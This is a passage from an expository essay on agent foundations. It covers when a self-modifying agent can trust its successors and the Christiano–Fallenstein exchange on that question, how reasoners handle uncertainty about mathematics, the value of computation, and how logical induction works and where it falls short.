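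One theorem simply assumes that such traps don't arise, which Demski and colleagues admit is close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions:

- A rewrite fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't set off further rewrites.
- Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
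- The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what it will choose.
- It is certain that the response that looks best for the other observation is also the one that fits best with its best choice now.
- It expects a response chosen by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best response it could specify now.

Suppose the agent considers fixing tomorrow's response today. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and a response tomorrow. By the last assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's response is the result of maximising over such combinations. From the other assumptions, it can conclude that it will choose its response that way tomorrow if it doesn't modify itself, so it has nothing to gain from fixing the response today. It concludes this by reasoning about how it will decide, without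 predicting the decision, as the Vingean principle requires.

Much of the argument depends on the last assumption. Suppose tomorrow's options are worth 5, 7 and 8. The agent has to expect at least 8 from whichever option it will calculate to be best. If it thought the calculation might go wrong, and expected only 7.5, it would rather commit today to the option worth 8. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice.

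They expect future work can relax the limit on rewrites, but not remove it. A learning agent can't find out whether it was wise to change its responses to infinitely many observations, because it will never have seen all the results.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the last assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. For example, if the agent expects 7.5 from that choice instead of 8, a rewrite can look at most 0.5 better. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the paper proves that this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average, under further conditions on what the agent learns and how its choices interact. One version of the result requires the agent to keep exploring.

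A low average error can hide occasional mistakes. If the agent misjudged its later choice by 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, its average error after 1,000 rounds would be 0.004, but it would have been tempted to rewrite itself four times. These mistakes do little harm if each rewrite changes a single response, as the paper assumes, but they could be disastrous if one rewrite could replace the whole agent.

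### Does the problem need its own solution?

Paul Christiano argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, that a good enough reasoner would handle successors without any special theory. It would estimate how well things will go if a given successor exists, just as it estimates other quantities. An agent that estimates as well as people do won't predictably overestimate or underestimate this, so it will value the successor appropriately.

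Christiano adds that people trust themselves as far as their record justifies, not because of an axiom. They treat their own judgements much as they would a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that something else may override. An agent that trusts itself this way has little trouble with self-referential sentences. If it learns that it gives a probability of 49% to the sentence "I give this sentence less than 50%", it changes its mind and believes the sentence.

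To keep the total risk below 1%, an agent that rewrote itself a billion times could accept a risk of only about one in a hundred billion per change. But Christiano points out that ten changes that each add 30% to efficiency multiply it more than thirteenfold. By then the agent is so much better at designing AI that the earlier work on safe changes is obsolete. With only ten changes, each could carry a risk of one in a thousand for a total of about 1%. The older version could also keep running and watch how the new one behaves.

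In a reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein concedes that ten or twenty supervised improvements would probably go well if the first agent shares our values, reasons as well as we do, and has a design clean enough for its makers to understand. Twenty improvements of 30% each would make the agent about 190 times as efficient, and it could then work out a more reliable method for later changes.

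Fallenstein doubts that anyone could be confident of having built such an agent. Tests might miss a fault that appears only on unfamiliar problems. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky had suggested that an agent able to prove fifty theorems that impressed leading mathematicians would probably keep its goals as it improved itself. Fallenstein objects that proving theorems doesn't test, for example, what an agent does with its goals when it abandons the picture of the world in which they made sense. People cope with strange new situations, but evolution may have selected them for that, so other intelligent systems might not.

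Fallenstein would therefore reserve something like formal proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. An AI that writes a database program could choose the program's algorithms by informal judgement and then prove that the finished code does what it should. Christiano replied that predicting how an AI will behave is part of making good predictions in general, and saw no such special role for proof.

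Christiano and Fallenstein are partly answering different questions. Christiano asks whether a capable agent can judge its successor, while Fallenstein mainly asks how people can judge the first agent. Fallenstein's doubts are reasonable, but they don't refute Christiano's answer about successors.

### What remains for a Bayesian agent

An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't face the Löbian obstacle. Because it is logically omniscient, it already knows whether S is consistent. It learns nothing from a proof in S and doesn't need one to act.

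An agent with limited reasoning can also avoid the obstacle by accepting high probability instead of proof. Löb's argument repeatedly uses the step from "A → B" and "A" to "B". Suppose an agent counts as believing whatever it considers at least 90% likely. If it gives 90% to each of the first two claims, it may give B only 80%, which is too low to count as belief, so the argument breaks down. If the agent requires certainty, no probability is lost at each step, and the obstacle can return.

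For most decisions the agent doesn't need certainty. Suppose it has a 95% chance of protecting the dam by itself. Its successor would have a 99% chance if its axioms are sound, and would certainly fail if they aren't. The agent should hand over if it is more than about 96% confident in the axioms, since 0.96 × 0.99 is just over 0.95.

An agent could gain confidence in its successor from evidence that falls short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that revises its estimate of a mathematical quantity when given new arguments. If such an estimator were shown that a good argument exists for the quantity being large, it could raise its estimate without being given the argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this. For instance, ZFC can prove that each finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC.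 It can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent, but an estimator could treat the result as evidence that they are, and drop that conclusion if a contradiction were found.

An agent that relies on proof must still make judgements about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that proves things about its environment has to assume a prior over environments, so its conclusions are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same prior. For example, a proof that a dam will hold is only as reliable as the flood probabilities it assumes.

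The agent still needs good estimates of how well it will reason later. An ideal agent has them by definition, but an agent that hasn't finished its calculations has to estimate how useful they will be before it knows the results. Demski and colleagues had to assume that it makes these estimates almost perfectly.

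## Reasoners that are uncertain about logic and mathematics

An agent that hasn't finished its calculations can improve its beliefs just by thinking. Suppose it wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Until it computes the digit, it should give the claim a probability of about 10%. It can then find the answer by running a program, without observing anything new about the world. An ideal Bayesian agent would give the claim a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, because the definition of π settles the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that if the claim is true, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

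In slides about the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues compare a digit of √10 with the roll of a ten-sided die:

| Claim | Credence after a minute | After a day | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The die shows 7, given a snapshot | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| The tenth digit of √10 is 7 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

An agent cannot learn how a hidden die landed by thinking about it. Thinking helps a little when the agent has a snapshot, because it has to work out what the picture implies. The agent can work out the digit by thinking alone.

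I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, called probabilities that change through reasoning alone "dynamic" and used chess as an example. A player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the evidence there is about whether White can force a win, but her probability should still change as she works through the moves.

Benthall claimed that an agent can improve its prior only with new data. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski considers the similar view that one can gain information only by observation, and finds no way to justify it unless the agent has unlimited computing power.

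### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

By the usual betting argument for coherence, an agent that is unsure about a digit of π is irrational, because someone who has computed the digit can sell it a bet that loses in every logically possible world. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why only those worlds should count. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can't see that the bet is bound to lose, so accepting it need not be irrational. Hacking proposed counting every world that is "personally possible", meaning that the agent has not yet ruled it out. Some of these worlds are logically impossible, such as one in which the digit is 7 when it is really 2.

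Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, turns this proposal into a full theory of belief. The agent's credence in each claim X must have the form

c(X) = Σ λ_w × v_w(X)

where the sum covers the personally possible worlds w, the weights λ_w add up to 1, and v_w(X) is 1 if X is true in w and 0 if it is false. If the agent has ruled out every logically impossible world and no others, this is ordinary coherence.

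Suppose a logic student has credences in three complicated formulas, A, B and C, where C has the form "A or B". Before she notices this, she has ruled out none of the eight combinations of true and false, so any credences are permissible, even a lower credence in C than in A. Once she notices, only four combinations remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in either A or B and no higher than the sum of those two credences.

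She then fills in a truth table and finds that A and B can't both be true. In Pettigrew's example, this changes the weights as follows:

| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her credence in A falls from 25% to 10%, in B from 67% to 60%, and in "A or B" from 75% to 70%. The calculation is the same as in conditionalization, but she could do it even if she had never had a credence in "A and B are both true". Pettigrew shows that an agent that plans to update differently is vulnerable to a series of bets that loses money in every personally possible world.

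Daniel Garber had used a related idea in 1983 to explain how Einstein could become more confident in general relativity by working out what it implied about Mercury's orbit. Garber gave the agent a credence in the claim that the theory entails the orbit. Suppose Einstein, already certain of the orbit, gave 30% to the theory being true and entailing it, 10% to the theory being true without entailing it, 20% to the theory being false but entailing it, and 40% to neither. His credence in the theory would be 40%. Discovering the entailment would rule out the second and fourth possibilities, and his credence would rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

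Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object to both proposals. Garber's agent must still be certain of every logical truth it can build from the sentences it is considering, however complex. Hacking's agent may be logically incompetent, because if it rules nothing out, none of its credences can be incoherent. Pettigrew replies to the second objection that such an agent can still be irrational for not having thought harder, if thinking would have been worth the effort.

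### What a calculation is worth

Good's theorem applies to calculations once the agent treats each possible answer as something it might learn. The difference is that calculations take time and energy. Pettigrew therefore says that an agent should do a calculation with a cost of r if

r < Σₖ P(Eₖ) × (value of the best act given Eₖ) − (value of the best act now)

where E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible results. The right-hand side is the value of the computation.

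Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The agent thinks this is 50% likely, so if it buys the ticket now, it expects to gain $1. If it computes the digit first, it will buy only when the digit is even, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $6, for an expected gain of $3. The computation is therefore worth $2. If the computer time costs 50 cents, the agent should compute the digit, for an expected gain of $2.50. If the computer time costs $3, computing first reduces the expected gain to zero, so the agent should buy the ticket without computing the digit.

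The same test explains why people judge some kinds of logical ignorance more harshly than others. A lecturer who has proved a basic law of logic a hundred times has no excuse for doubting it, because she could check it in seconds. A student in her first week would need longer to check it, and might reasonably have more important things to do with that time.

An ideal agent can do any calculation without using up time or other resources, so it should do every calculation that might matter. Pettigrew concludes that this is why such an agent should be logically omniscient. It need not know every fact about the world, because gathering evidence may still take resources.

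An agent with limited resources has to judge the value of thinking by its present credences, which may be poor. Suppose it is 99% sure, for no good reason, that the digit is odd. It won't buy the ticket, and it expects the computation to be worth only 0.01 × $6, or 6 cents. So it will refuse to spend 50 cents finding out, even if it is wrong about the digit. Hacking's approach gives no grounds for criticising this confidence, since it doesn't determine how probable a mathematical claim should be before the agent has proved or refuted it.

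### Deciding how long to decide

Working out that the computation was worth $2 was itself a calculation. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether computing the digit will cost 50 cents or $4, thinks the two equally likely, and can find out for 20 cents. Without finding out, it should buy the ticket now and expect $1, because computing first would bring in $3 at an average cost of $2.25, leaving only 75 cents. But it should find out, because it could then compute only if the cost is 50 cents, for a gain of $2.50, and otherwise buy now and expect $1. The average of those, minus the 20 cents, is $1.55.

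But the agent also had to think to reach that conclusion, and it could ask whether that thinking was worthwhile, then ask the same about that question, and so on forever. If each question costs 10 cents, thirty of them use up the $3 that the agent could have expected to gain from learning the digit for free.

In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman gave one answer to the regress of deciding how to decide. He started with the problem of which act to choose, then enlarged it to include the ways of deciding between those acts, the ways of choosing among those ways, and so on. He showed that, under certain conditions, this series has a fixed point, a problem that already contains every question about how to solve it, so enlarging it again adds nothing. The best option in that problem settles both how long to think and what to do. A limited agent can therefore be described as choosing optimally despite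 the regress, but the result doesn't give the agent a way to find the optimal choice with little computation.

The other main answer is to give the agent a stopping rule that it applies without deliberating about it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used such a rule in their work on how programs should choose their own calculations. The program estimates what each available calculation would be worth if it were the last one before acting. When none seems worth the time it would take, the program acts.

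This rule takes little computation, but it can make the agent stop calculating too early. Suppose the digit is even exactly when two other numbers are both even or both odd, and each number costs 50 cents to compute. Knowing only one of them would leave the agent 50% confident that the digit is even, so under this rule neither calculation has any value, and the agent buys the ticket for an expected gain of $1. If it had computed both numbers, its expected gain would have been $2.

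Someone still has to choose the stopping rule. A designer with plenty of time can choose it once for a program that will make millions of decisions, and that seems a sensible place to end the regress. But the designer can't always give the program the fastest method for each calculation, because Blum's theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program.

### What a computable Bayesian cannot do

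In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that no program can, in full generality, conditionalize on the results of its own calculations as if they were ordinary observations, like remarks from an honest speaker.

Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected, like the empty cup the friend chose to show in the game described earlier. The standard Bayesian advice is to update on the friend's choice to show that cup, which requires beliefs about how the friend chooses.

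Demski imagines a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another, and makes four assumptions about the listener:

- It gives some probability to the speaker eventually stating exactly the members of any set of statements that a program could list.
- It believes the speaker is honest, so it is certain of whatever the speaker states.
- Its credences in a statement and in the statement's negation never add up to more than 1.
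- Some program can compute its credences.

These assumptions can't all hold. By the first assumption, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is listing all the theorems of ordinary arithmetic. This hypothesis makes definite predictions, so after enough correct ones the listener's credence in it can rise above 50%. The listener then gives more than 50% probability to every theorem coming up eventually, and it believes whatever comes up. It must therefore give every theorem more than 50% now, including theorems that the speaker won't reach for a million years. By the third assumption, it must give every statement that arithmetic refutes less than 50%. A program that computed these credences could distinguish theorems from refutable statements by checking whether each statement's credence was above or below 50%, and logicians have proved that no program can distinguish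 them.

Demski only sketches the proof and leaves some formal details open. The argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about how long computations take. The listener's difficulty is in knowing what the speaker's remarks will eventually imply. The remarks themselves can be easy to predict, since the speaker could keep repeating "1 = 1" while working out the next theorem. Demski compares this to someone who can always predict how the next meeting with a friend will go but can't foresee that the friendship will turn into a romance.

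One possible solution is to deny that any speaker or observation is perfectly reliable. Demski replies that the problem returns if the listener assigns even a small probability to the speaker being perfectly honest, because the listener's beliefs conditional on that honesty would be uncomputable. A listener that assigned perfect honesty zero probability would avoid the problem. Demski finds this unappealing but has no strong argument against it.

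A defender of Bayesianism could also say that the theory describes an ideal, and that limited agents should move towards it by correcting their inconsistencies as they notice them. Demski answers that there are good and bad ways to correct an inconsistency. If someone's list of primes is shorter than her estimate of how many there should be, she could make the two agree by adding numbers that aren't prime. A limited agent needs standards for revising its beliefs, and the ideal doesn't supply them.

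### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction, a method devised by Garrabrant and colleagues, provides one such standard. It treats credences as prices. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a credence of 30%. The agent sets new prices every day while a separate program slowly prints theorems. By day n, for example, the program might have printed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

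A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the agent's prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with simple logic and the theorems printed so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

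Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share each day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and it gains 50 cents a day without risk from that day on. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If it buys ten shares of one claim at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once the other program prints a proof that at least one of the two claims is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true.

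The traditional betting argument requires an agent to be safe from every bookmaker, including one who has already computed the digit of π. Logical induction requires safety only from efficient strategies, and only from unlimited gains. A computable agent can meet this weaker standard. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. List all the efficient traders, and on day n consider the first n of them.
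2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one trading firm. Multiply the trades of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), so that the copies together can never lose the firm more than $2.
4. Search for prices at which the firm's trades for the day would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

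Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. An adjustment can therefore be defined that gradually raises the price of whatever the firm is buying and lowers the price of whatever it is selling. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries possible prices one after another until it finds some that are close enough to these.

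The firm's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, some copy of it would gain without limit. The other copies could lose the firm at most $2, so the firm would gain without limit too, which is impossible.

### What a logical inductor learns

The prices improve because traders could otherwise beat them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but this can't be proved in arithmetic for all inputs at once, and the only way to confirm it for a given input is to run the program. On day n, a logical inductor has to price the claim that the program's output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. If it kept setting this price well below $1, a trader could keep buying shares and profit when the claims were proved. Its prices for these claims must therefore approach $1, even if running the program on input n takes a billion times longer than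 the inductor has had by day n.

If a series of distant digits of π follows no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Each claim's price moves to $1 or $0 once the agent has had time to compute the digit. In the limit, the prices of all claims form coherent probabilities, with every theorem at 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a calibration result for a series of claims that the agent's axioms eventually settle. If the proportion of true claims among those the agent considered about 80% likely settles down to some value, that value is about 80%. This result concerns the agent's actual record, whereas Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent forecaster is certain she will be well calibrated, whether or not she will be.

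The condition that the proportion settles down is important. Suppose one unpredictable digit determines whether the next ten claims are all true or all false, another digit determines the next hundred, another the next thousand, and so on. The agent should price every claim at 50 cents, but after a billion true claims in a row its prices will look much too low. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average error repeatedly comes close to zero. The average error does shrink to zero if the agent can work out whether the earlier claims were true before pricing the next one.

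A logical inductor comes to know its own probabilities almost exactly, like the system that Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues described. A program can compute the inductor's probabilities.

Self-referential claims cause a logical inductor little trouble. An example is the claim "on day n, the price of this claim will be below 50 cents". It is true exactly when the agent considers it unlikely, like weather that always contradicts the forecast and so leaves every forecaster miscalibrated. If there is one such claim for every day, the prices approach 50 cents. Each claim priced even slightly below 50 cents is true and every other one is false, so a test that separated the claims at exactly 50 cents would still expose the agent's errors. But traders can't apply such a test, because their orders have to change gradually with the price. A logical inductor avoids the forecaster's problem only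 because it is held to a weaker standard of calibration.

The result on self-trust is roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

up to an error that shrinks to zero. If the agent supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident in a claim, it is now at least about 95% confident on that supposition, even if it currently thinks the claim unlikely. It also expects no predictable change, so today's price is close to today's average estimate of any later price. This is approximately the condition on later beliefs that Skyrms used to prove the value of evidence.

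The agent can't always defer to its later self about paradoxical claims such as "my later credence in this claim will be below 50%". The theorem allows for such claims by replacing the sharp threshold p with a slightly blurred one.

Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this kind of trust, because the trust falls short of proof. The agent comes to trust its axioms in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent becomes nearly certain by day n that its axioms yield no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n). But its credence that the axioms never lead to a contradiction always stays below 1.

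### Speed, deadlines and action

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. The algorithm sets prices by brute-force search, and its guarantees may take an enormous time to have any effect. The bounds on the trading firm show how weak these guarantees are at first. A copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before the firm's limits stop it. This maximum is $96 for the third trader on the list with a budget of $2, and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth with a budget of $1.

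The definition does not limit how bad the prices can be on any particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could gain an unlimited amount in a million days.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute a deadline by which a logical inductor's price for each theorem will have come within any chosen distance of $1. If such a program existed, one could test whether a claim is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the claim's price misses a deadline. The search would eventually find a proof if the claim is a theorem. Otherwise, the price would eventually miss a deadline, because it settles somewhere below $1. This procedure would decide for every claim whether it is a theorem, which no program can do.

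The agent can't learn some facts even in the limit. Suppose a program never halts but the axioms can't prove it. The agent learns not to expect the program to halt within any particular time that it can compute, but it always gives some credence to the program halting eventually. No computable method can both become coherent in the limit and approach certainty about every general claim as it checks more and more instances.

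A logical inductor only sets prices, so it isn't an agent in the full sense. It can't direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing which calculations are worth doing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how an agent that is still searching for proofs about another program could use the price of "my opponent will cooperate" as its current estimate. But the agent would still need a rule for turning such estimates into choices.

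To choose, the agent must also consider what would happen if it did things that it won't do. Suppose an agent with a fixed program is deciding whether to buy the ticket, and its program will lead it to decline. "The agent buys the ticket" is then a false mathematical claim, so anything follows logically from it. Before the agent has proved that it will decline, its prices may give sensible estimates of what would happen if it bought the ticket, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that they will.

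*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient. The agent faces a series of decisions, such as bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis it considers recommends an act and predicts the reward. Under this theory, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those whose acts keep delivering the high rewards predicted. Such agents learn, for example, to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff.

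This works for choices that the agent can repeat. An agent considering a permanent rewrite of its own program can try it only once, so it can't test a promise about that rewrite this way.
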